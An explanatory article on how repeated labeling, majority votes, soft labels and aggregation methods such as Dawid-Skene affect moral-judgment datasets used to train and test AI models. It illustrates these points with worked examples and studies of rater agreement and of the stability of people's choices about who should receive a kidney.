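# Repeated labeling and multi-format elicitation of moral judgments

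## What a moral label is and how it can be unreliable

Repeated labeling and multi-format elicitation are methods for collecting moral judgments as data for artificial intelligence. Developers show people short descriptions of situations, ask whether somebody in them acted wrongly, and use the verdicts to train a model or to check a model's own verdicts. People often answer differently when developers ask them again, reword the question or change the response scale. Repeated labeling collects more than one reply to the same situation, while multi-format elicitation presents the situation in more than one wording or on more than one scale. Both methods cost money that could pay for judgments on new situations.

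### One case, four answers

A *case* is one described situation or choice on which someone asks for a moral verdict. Here is one:

> Dana pays cash at a supermarket. At home she notices that the cashier gave her ten dollars too much change. The shop is a twenty-minute walk away. She keeps the money.

The case elaborates an example from ETHICS, a dataset of short moral scenarios that *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced to test language models. In the original example, a clerk gives a woman too much change, and she either knowingly leaves with it or returns it immediately. Hardly anyone would hesitate to judge either action. Dana found out late and would have to walk back to return the money, which is enough to make people disagree.

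Two imaginary *raters*, Priya and Tom, judge the case.

| Rater | Occasion | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Monday | Did Dana do something morally wrong? (yes / no) | yes |
| Tom | Monday | Did Dana do something morally wrong? (yes / no) | no |
| Priya | Thursday | Did Dana do something morally wrong? (yes / no) | no |
| Priya | Monday, a minute after her "yes" | How wrong was it, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely)? | 2 |

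Priya and Tom gave different answers, which is a lack of *agreement*. Priya's answer also changed between Monday and Thursday, so it lacks *stability*. Her "yes" and her 2 may not conflict, since a person can think that Dana did something slightly wrong. But a researcher who counts every rating below 4 as "not wrong" will record opposite verdicts even if she never changed her mind. That difference comes from the *format*, which is the question's wording and its response scale.

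Each row of the table is an *answer*: one rater's response to one case on one occasion in one format. The *label* is what the dataset records after someone combines the answers. A researcher who collected only Priya's first answer would store "wrong". One who collected all three yes/no answers and took the majority would store "not wrong", but would count Priya twice. A *soft label* keeps the proportions, which here are one third "wrong" and two thirds "not wrong".

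Real raters do behave like Priya. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. On average, participants changed their answer to the same pair 6–20% of the time.

### Three targets, three kinds of error

Suppose 100 people judge Dana's case, and 60 say "wrong" while 40 say "not wrong". Whether the 40 made a mistake depends on the *target*, the thing the label should capture.

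One possible target is the correct verdict about Dana, which raters report imperfectly. *Rater accuracy* is the probability p that a single answer matches the target verdict. If keeping the money was wrong, 40 people erred and p is 0.6 on this case. If keeping it was fine, 60 people erred and p is 0.4, so asking more people of the same kind will make the mistaken label look more secure.

A label can also be meant to record the majority verdict of a stated population. In that case, people in the minority aren't mistaken. The label is wrong if it records the minority's verdict, which can happen when the sample is small or drawn from a different population. In one check of how much the population matters, Hendrycks and colleagues had ten English-speaking workers from India relabel each short commonsense case in their test set. The Indian majority matched the existing, mostly American labels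 93.9% of the time. They suspected that idioms and misunderstandings caused many of the mismatches. If a mismatch reflected a real difference in moral outlook, neither label would be wrong, provided each was published with its population stated.

The target can also be the spread of verdicts itself. If verdicts split 60–40, with the majority saying "wrong", the label should record that split, and "wrong" alone is an error. A badly estimated spread is also an error. Three raters, for example, can never produce a 60–40 split, and the closest they can get is 67–33.

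The answers look the same in all three situations. An answer picked at random has a 40% chance of differing from the verdict "wrong", whether the dissenters are confused or hold a real minority view. No statistic computed from the split alone can distinguish these cases, so whoever builds the dataset has to choose the target and justify that choice on other grounds.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, distinguishes errors, such as slips of attention, from plausible variation, which arises when a case is ambiguous, a rater is unsure, people truly disagree or several answers are right. Plank considers separating the two an open problem. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, divide the sources of trouble into error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the rater. In Dana's case, someone who skims the text and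 thinks the cashier gave her too little has made an error. Someone who wonders whether Dana half-noticed at the till has found an ambiguity. If two careful readers disagree about whether a supermarket's small loss matters, their disagreement is subjective, and rewriting the case won't remove it.

Labels can also be wrong when raters agree. Harvey and colleagues distinguish reliability, whether repeating a measurement would give the same result, from validity, whether it measures the right thing. They point out that raters can agree because they share a misreading. If most raters assumed that Dana noticed at the till, they would condemn her almost unanimously for something the text does not describe. People who manage annotation projects often treat the majority answer as a "silver label", a stand-in for the truth. Harvey and colleagues object that even highly reliable answers may not match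 the truth, which may itself be unknown or contested.

The choice of target also arises with a single rater. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one, some average or neither. They answer that it depends on why the preference changed. Priya's Thursday answer is the better target if she thought the question over after Monday, but it shouldn't be the target if she was tired on Thursday. We can't tell which happened from a bare "no".

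### How a label trains a model

In supervised learning, a developer feeds the text of a case into a model, which returns a probability q that the verdict is "wrong". A formula called the loss measures how far q lies from the label, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the loss smaller. Then it moves on to more cases. With the single label "wrong", the usual loss is

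−log q,

which is smallest at q = 1. With the soft label 60–40, it becomes

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q),

which is smallest at q = 0.6. The same hundred answers therefore push a model towards certainty or towards a measured split, depending on how somebody combined them.

Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) note in *Scruples* that when a model gives a verdict a probability of 0.5, this can mean either a 50% chance that everyone picks that verdict or full confidence that half of the people do. They instead have the model output a distribution over the possible splits of people's answers. Training it that way requires the counts of answers for each case, which a majority label doesn't record.

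Preference comparisons work differently. The rater sees two options and picks the better one, and the model learns a score U for each option. Hendrycks and colleagues trained on pairs of scenarios in this way, with the loss

−log σ(U(a) − U(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>),

for a pair in which raters ranked a above b. The loss falls as the winner's score pulls away from the loser's. If 60% of the stored answers favour a, the best gap between the scores is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. If the dataset keeps only the winner, the loss goes on falling however wide the gap grows, and a near-tie trains the model in the same direction as a landslide.

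Chatbot developers apply the same idea to replies through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Suppose Dana asks a chatbot whether she has to take the ten dollars back. Raters compare two candidate replies. Developers train a scoring model on the raters' choices, then use it to train the chatbot towards replies that score well. Each choice reflects the rater's moral verdict mixed with their taste in tone and length.

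### How a label tests a model

To test a model, the developer gives it cases it has not trained on and counts how often its verdict matches the label. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar describe existing moral evaluations as focused mainly on whether models can match human judgments.

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 500 ETHICS cases, collecting new answers from three people per case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of cases. The human raters agreed among themselves at almost the same rate, 88.1%. At that level, a mismatch may reflect an error in the model's answer or in the label, and the score does not show which. Machidon and colleagues call their majority label a pragmatic comparison point and do not treat it as moral truth.

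They also asked for reasons. On the commonsense cases, the raters' choices of moral principles overlapped more with one another (0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1) than with the models' choices (0.35). A label that records only the verdict cannot show this difference, no matter how many people agree on it.

### Where human moral judgments still enter

Some developers don't rely on crowd verdicts about single cases. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* says the post-training of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, aimed for behaviour that fits the values in a written constitution. Much of the moral judgment is then contained in that document. Someone still has to decide what goes into it, and crowd answers can help with that decision.

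For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts where the ideal behaviour is a matter of opinion. A model also ranked the replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. OpenAI changed the Spec in response to some of the disagreements.

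*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned material from the same study into scoring criteria for 986 prompts, with an average of 16.7 participants per prompt, and used the criteria to compare models. One version of the dataset keeps criteria that contradict each other, because the aim was not to find a single correct answer. In a follow-up, individual raters preferred the higher-scoring reply in a little over 60% of comparisons, while the scores matched the order of the averaged crowd ranking on about 75% of pairs. The two measures are not quite the same, but one would expect this gap if individual answers vary a lot around a steadier group view.

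Preference data have usually lacked the repeated answers needed to see this. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents its dataset, *Community Alignment*, as the first preference dataset in which several people judge the same prompt. It has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people answered.

### How many answers moral datasets collect

Researchers building datasets of moral verdicts have asked several people for their judgments since at least 2020, though practice varies widely. ETHICS, Scruples and *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) all date from that year. *Social Chemistry 101* is a collection of everyday social rules, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am".

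| Dataset | Part | Answers per case | Treatment of splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | justice, deontology, short commonsense cases | 5 | keep the case if at least 4 agree |
| ETHICS | virtue | 3 | keep the trait if all 3 agree |
| ETHICS | utilitarianism | 7 | keep the set if a majority agrees with every adjacent ranking |
| ETHICS | long commonsense cases from Reddit | at least 100 votes | keep the case if 95% of votes agree |
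| Social Chemistry 101 | 292,000 rules | about 1.25 on average | several answers only for a subset |
| Social Chemistry 101 | 400 rules | 50 | used to study differences between raters |
| Scruples | 32,766 anecdotes from Reddit | median 8 | keep the counts |
| Scruples | 10,000 pairs of actions | 5, or 10 in development and test sets | keep the counts |

The numbers are less comparable than they look because the Reddit votes in ETHICS include upvotes on comments. An upvote endorses a verdict that someone else wrote, so 100 votes do not represent 100 separate answers.

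Dana's case would fare differently in each dataset. Scruples would store the counts. In Social Chemistry 101, one worker would probably estimate what share of people agree that keeping the money is bad, and might tick "~50%, controversial". Estimating disagreement this way takes little effort, but the result depends on who makes the estimate. Forbes and colleagues found that women and city dwellers tended to expect more agreement. ETHICS aims for clear-cut cases, so it should exclude Dana's, but it might not. If five raters are drawn at random from a population where 60% say "wrong" and 40% say "not wrong", at least four say "wrong" in 34% of draws and at least four say "not wrong" in another 9%. A contested case would therefore pass the four-of-five rule more than 40% of the time, sometimes with the minority's verdict as its label.

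Later researchers have returned to the records with many answers per case. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) tests language models on the 400 rules with 50 answers each. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) draws on 684,360 Reddit comments and keeps every verdict, whereas earlier work reduced them to one. Large sets of answers are rare because collecting them limits *coverage*, the number and variety of cases in a dataset. The fifty answers on Dana's dilemma could instead have been one answer each on fifty other people's dilemmas. Plank lists the balance between the amount of data and the number of raters among the field's open challenges.

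Three remedies for unreliable labels draw on the same limited budget. *Redundancy* means collecting several answers to a case, usually from different people, and combining them into one label. *Multi-format elicitation* means asking about the case in several wordings or on several scales, so that the label does not depend on just one. *Repeated cases* means showing the same rater a case again without warning, to find people who answer carelessly.

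## Asking several people and combining their answers

The argument for asking several raters goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who worked out in 1785 how the size of a voting body affects its chance of reaching the right decision. Applied to moral labels, the argument assumes that each case has a target verdict, that each rater gives that verdict more often than not, and that raters make mistakes independently of one another. A majority is then wrong only when more than half of the raters make a mistake on the same case, which happens less often than a single rater making one.

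The reasoning is valid, and its premises are close to true for a question like "does this picture contain a bird?", but all of them are more doubtful in moral cases.

### How much a majority vote gains

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the formula for raters who all have the same accuracy p. With 2N + 1 raters, an odd number so that votes can't tie, the majority label matches the target with probability

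q = Σ C(2N+1, i) · p<sup>2N+1−i</sup> · (1−p)<sup>i</sup>, summed from i = 0 to N.

In this sum, i is the number of raters who err, and C(2N+1, i) is the number of ways to choose them. For three raters the sum is p³ + 3p²(1−p), where the first term is the probability that all three are right and the second is the probability that exactly two are. At p = 0.7 this is 0.343 + 0.441, or about 0.78.

| Accuracy of one rater | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
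|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |

Extra raters help most when each one is moderately accurate. If each rater is right 90% of the time, three raters remove most of the error, leaving little for the next eight to correct. At 60%, accuracy improves slowly, and a majority vote needs about 65 raters to reach 95%. At 50%, the vote is no better than chance however many people take part, and below 50%, every added pair of raters makes the label less likely to be correct.

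The meaning of p depends on the target. Suppose the target is the majority verdict of a stated population, and the raters are randomly sampled from that population and answer honestly. Then p is the share of the population that holds the majority view, so it can't fall below 0.5. Random sampling makes the raters' answers independent, and the formula describes an ordinary opinion poll.

If the target is the correct verdict, nothing guarantees that p exceeds 0.5. There also has to be a correct verdict. *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this the controversial philosophical premise of the approach. The entry adds that the premise is weaker than it sounds, because the theorems require only that some fact settles correctness before the vote and independently of it. A moral standard that a society has already constructed would do,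 so one needn't believe in moral truths that hold regardless of what anyone thinks.

If the goal is to measure how verdicts vary, there is no single answer to find by voting, and the same formula describes how quickly a majority label removes minority verdicts.

### Some cases are harder than others

Sheng and colleagues assume that a rater is equally accurate on every case, which they acknowledge is a simplification. This is a bad assumption for moral datasets, because hardly anyone misjudges a case of theft from a blind beggar, while people disagree about the case of Dana's ten dollars.

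In a dataset where half the cases are easy (p = 0.95) and half are hard (p = 0.55), the average accuracy is 0.75. For that average, the formula gives 90% accuracy with five votes, but the actual accuracy is 80%. Five votes raise accuracy from 0.95 to nearly 1 on the easy cases and from 0.55 to only 0.59 on the hard ones, so the gain over a single rater is about 5 percentage points, not 15. Anyone who measures average accuracy on a few test cases and looks up the benefit of five raters in the table will therefore overestimate it, unless the cases are about equally hard.

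The problem is worse if some cases mislead most people. Suppose 80% of the cases have p = 0.85 and the other 20% have p = 0.35, perhaps because most readers skim past the sentence that matters. The average is again 0.75. The majority label is right on 83% of cases with five or seven raters, but its accuracy then declines slowly towards 80% as more raters are added. Each increase makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the misleading cases, and beyond seven raters this loss outweighs the remaining gains on the other cases. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, the majority's error rate approaches the share of situations in which raters do worse than chance as the number of raters grows.

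As with Dana's 60–40 split, a dataset builder can't tell from the answers alone which cases are misleading.

### Errors that raters share

Raters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes. They may have grown up with the same norms, signed up through the same recruitment site, or read the same ambiguous sentence. The wording of the question can also push all of them in one direction, and adding more raters can't fix that.

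The usual measure is the correlation r between two raters' errors across cases. It is 0 if one rater's error is no clue to the other's, and 1 if they always err together. Averaging k independent errors of equal variance divides the variance by k. If each pair of errors correlates at r, the variance of the average is 1 + (k − 1)r times as large as that. The k raters therefore steady the average only as much as

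k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent raters would. Ten raters with r = 0.2 count as about 3.6. A thousand count as just under 5, since the expression can never exceed 1/r.

Most studies of how shared errors reduce the benefit of combining answers have used language models as raters. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models picked the better of two chatbot replies. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.206, which made them equivalent to 3.51 independent raters. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority verdict of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent raters. Independent raters with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, but the models reached 72%, about the same as the best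 single model. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Models from different companies shared nearly as many errors as models from the same company. GPT-4o and the other models on the panel are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to newer models. Some of the "errors" may also have been defensible readings, since the people were themselves divided on many of the sentences.

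The evidence for people is thinner. Kohli estimates that ten human answers to the same sentence questions count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, which implies r between about 0.08 and 0.16. The estimate comes from drawing ten answers at random from the hundred collected for each item. This captures the correlation that arises because some items are harder than others, but not the correlation between particular people who share an outlook, so it probably understates r for a small panel recruited from one place. None of these studies used moral cases.

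Differences in difficulty between cases alone produce a good deal of correlation between raters. In both of my invented datasets, the one with hard cases and the one with misleading cases, r is about 0.21 even when raters answer each case independently of one another.

 

Five raters count as 2.7 in both the dataset with hard cases and the dataset with misleading ones, yet an unlimited crowd would label every case correctly in the first and only 80% in the second. The effective number of raters therefore doesn't measure accuracy, and putting 2.7 or 3.6 into the majority formula would be a mistake. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) similarly warns that the expression for the effective number describes how errors average out, not how often a majority is right.

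Condorcet's argument assumes that people are right more often than not and that their answers are independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that these two premises are rarely plausible together. Over a large and varied set of cases, people are plausibly right more often than not, but their errors correlate because some cases fool many of them at once. For a single case, with its wording and everything else raters have in common held fixed, their answers become roughly independent, but there is no guarantee that people do better than chance on that case.

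### When one rater is better than the vote

Raters also differ in skill. Sheng and colleagues work out the case of three raters with accuracies p − d, p and p + d, whose majority is right with probability

−2p³ + 2pd² + 3p² − d².

If three raters have accuracies of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and make independent errors, their majority vote has an accuracy of 0.80. The best rater alone would have scored 0.90, because the other two outvote that rater's correct answers more often than they outvote the wrong ones. If the middle rater's accuracy is 0.7 and the other two are d above and d below it, the vote beats the best rater only when d is below about 0.09.

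That comparison is a little unfair to voting, because it assumes somebody knows who the best rater is. Picking one of the three at random gives an average accuracy of 0.70, and the vote clearly improves on that. If the accuracies are known, weighting the votes works better than either equal votes or a random pick. For independent raters who are equally good at spotting both verdicts, the best weight is ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the rater's accuracy. This gives 0 for the coin-flipper, 0.85 for the rater at 0.7 and 2.2 for the one at 0.9. With these weights, the strongest rater always overrules the other two, so the label is right 90% of the time. However, the accuracies are difficult to find out when nobody has an answer key.

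### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for medical records, where several doctors note the same fact about a patient and nobody knows for certain which of them is right. Their idea is to estimate the labels and the raters' error rates together, going back and forth between the two:

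1. Give every case a provisional label, usually its majority verdict.
2. Treat those labels as true and count how often each rater matches them, separately for cases labeled "wrong" and cases labeled "not wrong". Also count what share of all cases carries the label "wrong".
3. Use these counts to work out, for each case, the probability that the target verdict is "wrong". Raters with better records carry more weight.
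4. Go back to step 2 with the new probabilities, so that a case with an 80% chance of being "wrong" counts as 0.8 of a "wrong" case and 0.2 of a "not wrong" one. Stop when the numbers settle.

Step 3 applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the share of cases that are "wrong" by the probability, for each rater, that they would give the answer they gave if the case were "wrong". It then calculates the same product for "not wrong". The probability that the case is "wrong" is the first product divided by the sum of both.

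Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give a numerical example, which fits moral verdicts easily. Suppose 20% of cases are "wrong", and three raters have these records:

| Rater | Says "wrong" when the target is "wrong" | Says "wrong" when the target is "not wrong" | Answer to this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.40 | wrong |
| B | 0.65 | 0.30 | wrong |
| C | 0.90 | 0.20 | not wrong |

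The product for "wrong" is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. For "not wrong" it is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. So the probability of "wrong" is only 0.11, although two of the three raters chose it. This is partly because "wrong" cases are rare in this dataset. If both verdicts were equally common, the probability would be 0.34, and C's verdict would still be more likely than the one the other two chose.

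The method can handle some bad raters. Someone who ticks "wrong" 90% of the time without reading contributes the same factor to both products, so the factor cancels. Someone who is too strict but consistent can still be informative, because the method estimates that person's strictness and adjusts for it.

It also has requirements that moral datasets often fail to meet. The sets of cases that raters label have to overlap. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) studied 35,108 tweets that 23 trained raters had tagged for moral values such as fairness and loyalty. Some groups of raters had no tweets in common, so there was no way to place everyone's skill on one scale. Each rater also has to judge many cases, because even with a perfect answer key, a rater who gets 80 out of 100 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 72% to 88%.

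A deeper problem is that the answers alone don't determine which way round the labels go. If we swap every inferred "wrong" label with "not wrong" and treat good raters as bad and bad raters as good, the model fits the data exactly as well. Starting from the majority verdict picks one of these two solutions, which in effect assumes that most raters do better than chance. Passonneau and Carpenter accept that the model can't separate truth from lies if too many raters systematically answer against the truth. According to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), when the original method was introduced, nobody understood under what conditions it converges or the data determine the error rates. Later researchers proved results for special cases.

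The method also doesn't correct errors that raters share. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that the model assumes raters answer independently once the true label is fixed. When raters share a misreading, their answers agree, so the method rates them as accurate and gives them more weight. On one of Kohli's sentence tasks, it scored 70.7%, compared with 72.0% for a plain majority vote. On another, it scored 89.5%, compared with 88.7% for the majority vote.

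Later models relax some of the assumptions. GLAD, described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), gives each rater a skill α and each case an ease β, and sets the probability of a right answer to 1/(1 + e<sup>−αβ</sup>). When β is near 0, even a skilled rater has about a 50% chance of being right, so disagreeing with the other raters on that case does little to lower the rater's estimated skill. GLAD therefore accounts for uneven difficulty, but it still assumes one right answer per case.

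### When a moral minority looks like poor raters

Say five careful people judge 100 cases. They all agree on 70 of them. The other 30 involve small losses to large companies. Four people label these "wrong", but the fifth, Tom, labels them "not wrong" because he thinks such losses don't matter morally. The Dawid–Skene method starts from the majority labels, so it estimates Tom's accuracy at 70% and the others' at close to 100%. It then gives his answers less weight on every case, including those where his view of large companies plays no role.

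Someone who reads 40 of the cases and flips a coin on the other 60 would also end up at about 70%. The full method can distinguish the two to some extent, because Tom's departures all go in one direction and the coin-flipper's go both ways. But it would treat Tom's departures as a bias to correct for, because the mathematics has no way to represent the possibility that he has a different and defensible moral view.

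*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) tested methods of combining answers by simulating 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, with five raters judging each of 500 items. On some items the groups held opposite views, and some raters answered at random part of the time. Majority vote, Dawid–Skene and three related methods recovered the majority group's verdicts well, but they got the minority's verdicts wrong more often as the share of divisive items rose. This is expected of any method that returns a single label, but it shows that more sophisticated methods of combining answers don't prevent the problem. MACE, which is designed to detect careless answers, also estimated the raters' competence less accurately than a model given the raters' groups. Its estimates correlated with the true values at 0.58, compared with 0.81 for the other model.

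Dissent in real data can reflect either a considered view or noise. In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) sampled 100 posts on which raters had disagreed about sexism, and an expert judged 69% of the disagreements to be valid differences of opinion. The test was lenient, since an answer counted as valid if somebody could explain and justify it, yet nearly a third of the disagreements were still noise, which is too much to ignore. In a second dataset, subtle categories such as backhanded compliments and support for mistreating individual women made up 26% of labels when the researchers kept the least popular answer, compared with 11% under majority vote.

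Ren and colleagues trained a model to predict what each rater would say about a tweet. Adding the rater's identity to the model's input raised its score from 62.6 to 72.8 out of 100, so much of the disagreement between raters follows stable personal patterns. I would be cautious about attributing all of these patterns to moral outlook.

A rater who habitually overlooks one of the moral categories is predictable too.

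It makes sense to check whether one answer key fits the raters before scoring them against it. Anthropologists do this with cultural consensus theory, which *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) compares to working out the answer key to a test while grading the people who took it. The researcher builds a table of how closely each pair of raters agrees, then checks whether one pattern explains most of the table. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) cites the rule of thumb that the table's largest eigenvalue, which measures how much the main pattern explains, should be at least three times the next largest. Several datasets in that paper fell a little short of this ratio, but the model still worked well on them.

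Answers can pass the check even when a minority of raters disagrees with the rest. Suppose 10 of 100 raters form a dissenting group, and answers correlate at 0.5 within each group and at 0.3 between the groups. The ratio is then about 13, far above the threshold. The theory's name for each person's score, "competence", can also mislead. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), who applied the theory to survey answers on ethical and other values in *Carefully Considering Culture*, warn that a high score means closeness to the majority pattern, not better knowledge.

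If a single answer key doesn't fit all raters, a researcher can use several. Ivey and colleagues' model, NUTMEG, estimates a separate verdict for each group of raters while still discounting careless answers. It recovered both groups' verdicts in simulations, but these favored the model because everyone in a group shared one opinion, as it assumes. The model also needs more answers per case when a group is small. When the minority made up 30% of raters, five answers per case were enough for 92% accuracy on its verdicts, but at 10%, even fifteen weren't enough. On real data, the model helped with judgments of politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness.

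NUTMEG requires each rater's group membership as input. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead sorts raters into clusters by how often they agree and gives each cluster its own label. It sets the number of clusters to the smallest number of answers that any case received, which has no obvious connection to the number of moral outlooks.

### Majority labels or soft labels

A soft label avoids choosing a single verdict for each case. Some training software accepts only one label per case, so Sheng and colleagues suggest entering the case once for each verdict that raters gave and weighting the copies. Whether a soft label is better than a majority label depends on the target.

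If the goal is to identify the correct verdict, the label should store the probability that a verdict is correct rather than the share of raters who chose it. Suppose six of ten raters say "wrong" and four say "not wrong". If the raters are independent, each has an accuracy of 0.7, and both verdicts were equally likely beforehand, the probability that "wrong" is correct is 0.84. A soft label of 0.6 would understate the evidence. The Dawid–Skene method estimates this kind of probability, so it is suitable when there is reason to think that raters do better than chance on the cases in question. When they may not, as with cases that depend on an easily missed detail, a few carefully chosen raters are more useful than a large crowd.

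If the label should record a population's majority verdict, each sampled person should get one vote. Weighting people by how often they agree with others would be a mistake, since dissenters belong to the population too. The label's reliability depends on who the raters are and how many there are. Identifying the majority with 95% probability takes nine randomly chosen raters if the population is split 75–25, about 65 if it is split 60–40, and about 270 if it is split 55–45. Most moral datasets collect far fewer raters than close cases need, so their labels on those cases are weak evidence of what the majority thinks.

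When the goal is to capture the spread of opinion, majority labels distort it, and adding raters makes the distortion worse. Suppose people split 60–40 in favour of "wrong" on each of 1,000 cases. With one rater per case, about 600 of the labels will be "wrong", the right proportion. With a majority of five it's about 680, and with a majority of 101 about 980. A model trained on those labels learns to predict near-unanimity where people are divided. Soft labels keep the proportion at 60% on average, however many raters there are.

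Any single soft label can still be far off. With five raters, the standard error of a 60% share is 22 percentage points, and with fifty it is 7. Soft labels also include careless answers along with real dissent. If careful people split 90–10 on a case and a fifth of the raters answer at random, the expected label is 82–18, and more than half of the apparent dissent is noise. Adding raters won't reduce the noise's expected share of the label. However, *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites earlier work on sentence meaning in which disagreement persisted as researchers collected more answers, and noise alone couldn't account for it.

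A model trained to reproduce the spread of answers should also be tested on how well it does so. *What Majority Labels Hide* describes shared tasks, in which research teams compete on the same data. These tasks score a model by adding up the differences between the predicted and observed shares. On a 60–40 case, a model that predicts 90–10 is off by 0.6 and one that predicts 55–45 is off by 0.1, but counting correct verdicts would give both full marks because both predict the majority answer.

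## Asking the same person again

Suppose 100 people judge Dana's case and 50 of them say "wrong". Perhaps 50 people firmly condemn her and 50 firmly don't. Or all 100 may find the case a toss-up, and each would give a different answer next week about half the time. We can distinguish these situations by asking the same people again, but not from one round of answers.

### Stability and agreement

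We can put agreement and stability on the same scale by measuring agreement as the chance that two people give the same answer, and stability as the chance that one person gives the same answer twice. If 50 people firmly say "wrong" and 50 firmly say "not wrong", agreement is about 50% and stability is 100%. If everyone picks between the two answers at random with equal odds, both are 50%.

In general, let w be a rater's own probability of answering "wrong" to a case. If the rater's answers on different occasions are independent, stability exceeds agreement by

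2 × Var(w),

where Var(w) is the variance of w across raters. The gap is therefore a measure of how much people differ in their leanings. If there is no gap, raters disagree only because each of them wavers.

Some researchers measure stability differently, as the share of a person's answers that go to their more frequent choice. Someone who says "wrong" eight times out of ten is 80% stable by this measure, which can't fall below 50%. But two of those ten answers picked at random match only 64% of the time. Figures from the two measures can't be compared without converting them.

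### Choosing who gets a kidney

The most detailed evidence on moral stability comes from choices between kidney patients. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed people profiles of two fictional patients and asked which one should get the only available kidney. Participants made 60 choices per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and the same six pairs of patients appeared in every session. To make the repetition harder to notice, the researchers switched which patient was on the left and shuffled the order of the patients' features. Excluding anyone who had answered fewer than half of the questions left 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

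Three of the six repeated pairs in the second study were easy, with over 99% of answers favouring the same patient. Stability, the share of answers that matched a participant's own usual answer, was at least 99% for these pairs. The other three pairs divided people, and stability fell to 86–88%. Only five of the 52 participants answered all six pairs the same way throughout. In the first study, only one of the three pairs that the researchers expected to divide people did so, and its stability was 90%.

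For one pair of patients in the second study, participants disagreed with each other much more often than they changed their own answers. Patient A would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent. Patient B would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no dependents, but was obese. Answers split 53–47, so two people's answers would match about half the time. Individuals gave their usual answer 86% of the time. Given how much that rate varied between participants, two answers from the same person matched roughly 80% of the time. Most of the split therefore came from people with different leanings, but individuals changing their answers contributed a good deal.

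Participants took longer when they departed from their usual answer on this pair (13.7 seconds on average) than when they kept to it (9.1 seconds), so haste doesn't explain the wavering. Misclicks are also an unlikely explanation, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. The number of features that differed between the patients didn't matter much either, since one easy pair differed on all five and was still 99% stable.

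The best predictor of whether participants changed their answers was how close the choice was for them. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, then used those weights to score both patients. Participants' answers were less stable when the two scores were closer. On the divisive pairs, the rank correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.54.

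The researchers also trained a separate model on each session's answers. The predictions of models from two sessions with the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with about 74% for models of different people. This comparison understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because each single-session model learned from about 60 answers, while the models of different people learned from all of their sessions. Limited data make models disagree even if the person is perfectly consistent. When the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule, the models for different sessions still agreed only 88–89% of the time.

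The later experiment by Keswani and colleagues had many more participants. Of the 1,410 people who started, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions, which were about 45 hours apart on average. Each session showed the same six pairs of patients twice. In the simplest pair, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other, while in the most complex, four features favoured each patient. People departed from their usual choice in 6–20% of answers, and did so more often on pairs with more trade-offs. People who took more features into account also gave less stable answers.

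Keswani and colleagues then trained models to predict the choices. Neural networks, each trained on one person's answers, had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group of participants than for the most stable. For GPT-2, an early language model trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points. Some of this error is unavoidable. If a person gives their usual answer 86% of the time, a model that always predicts it will still be wrong 14% of the time.

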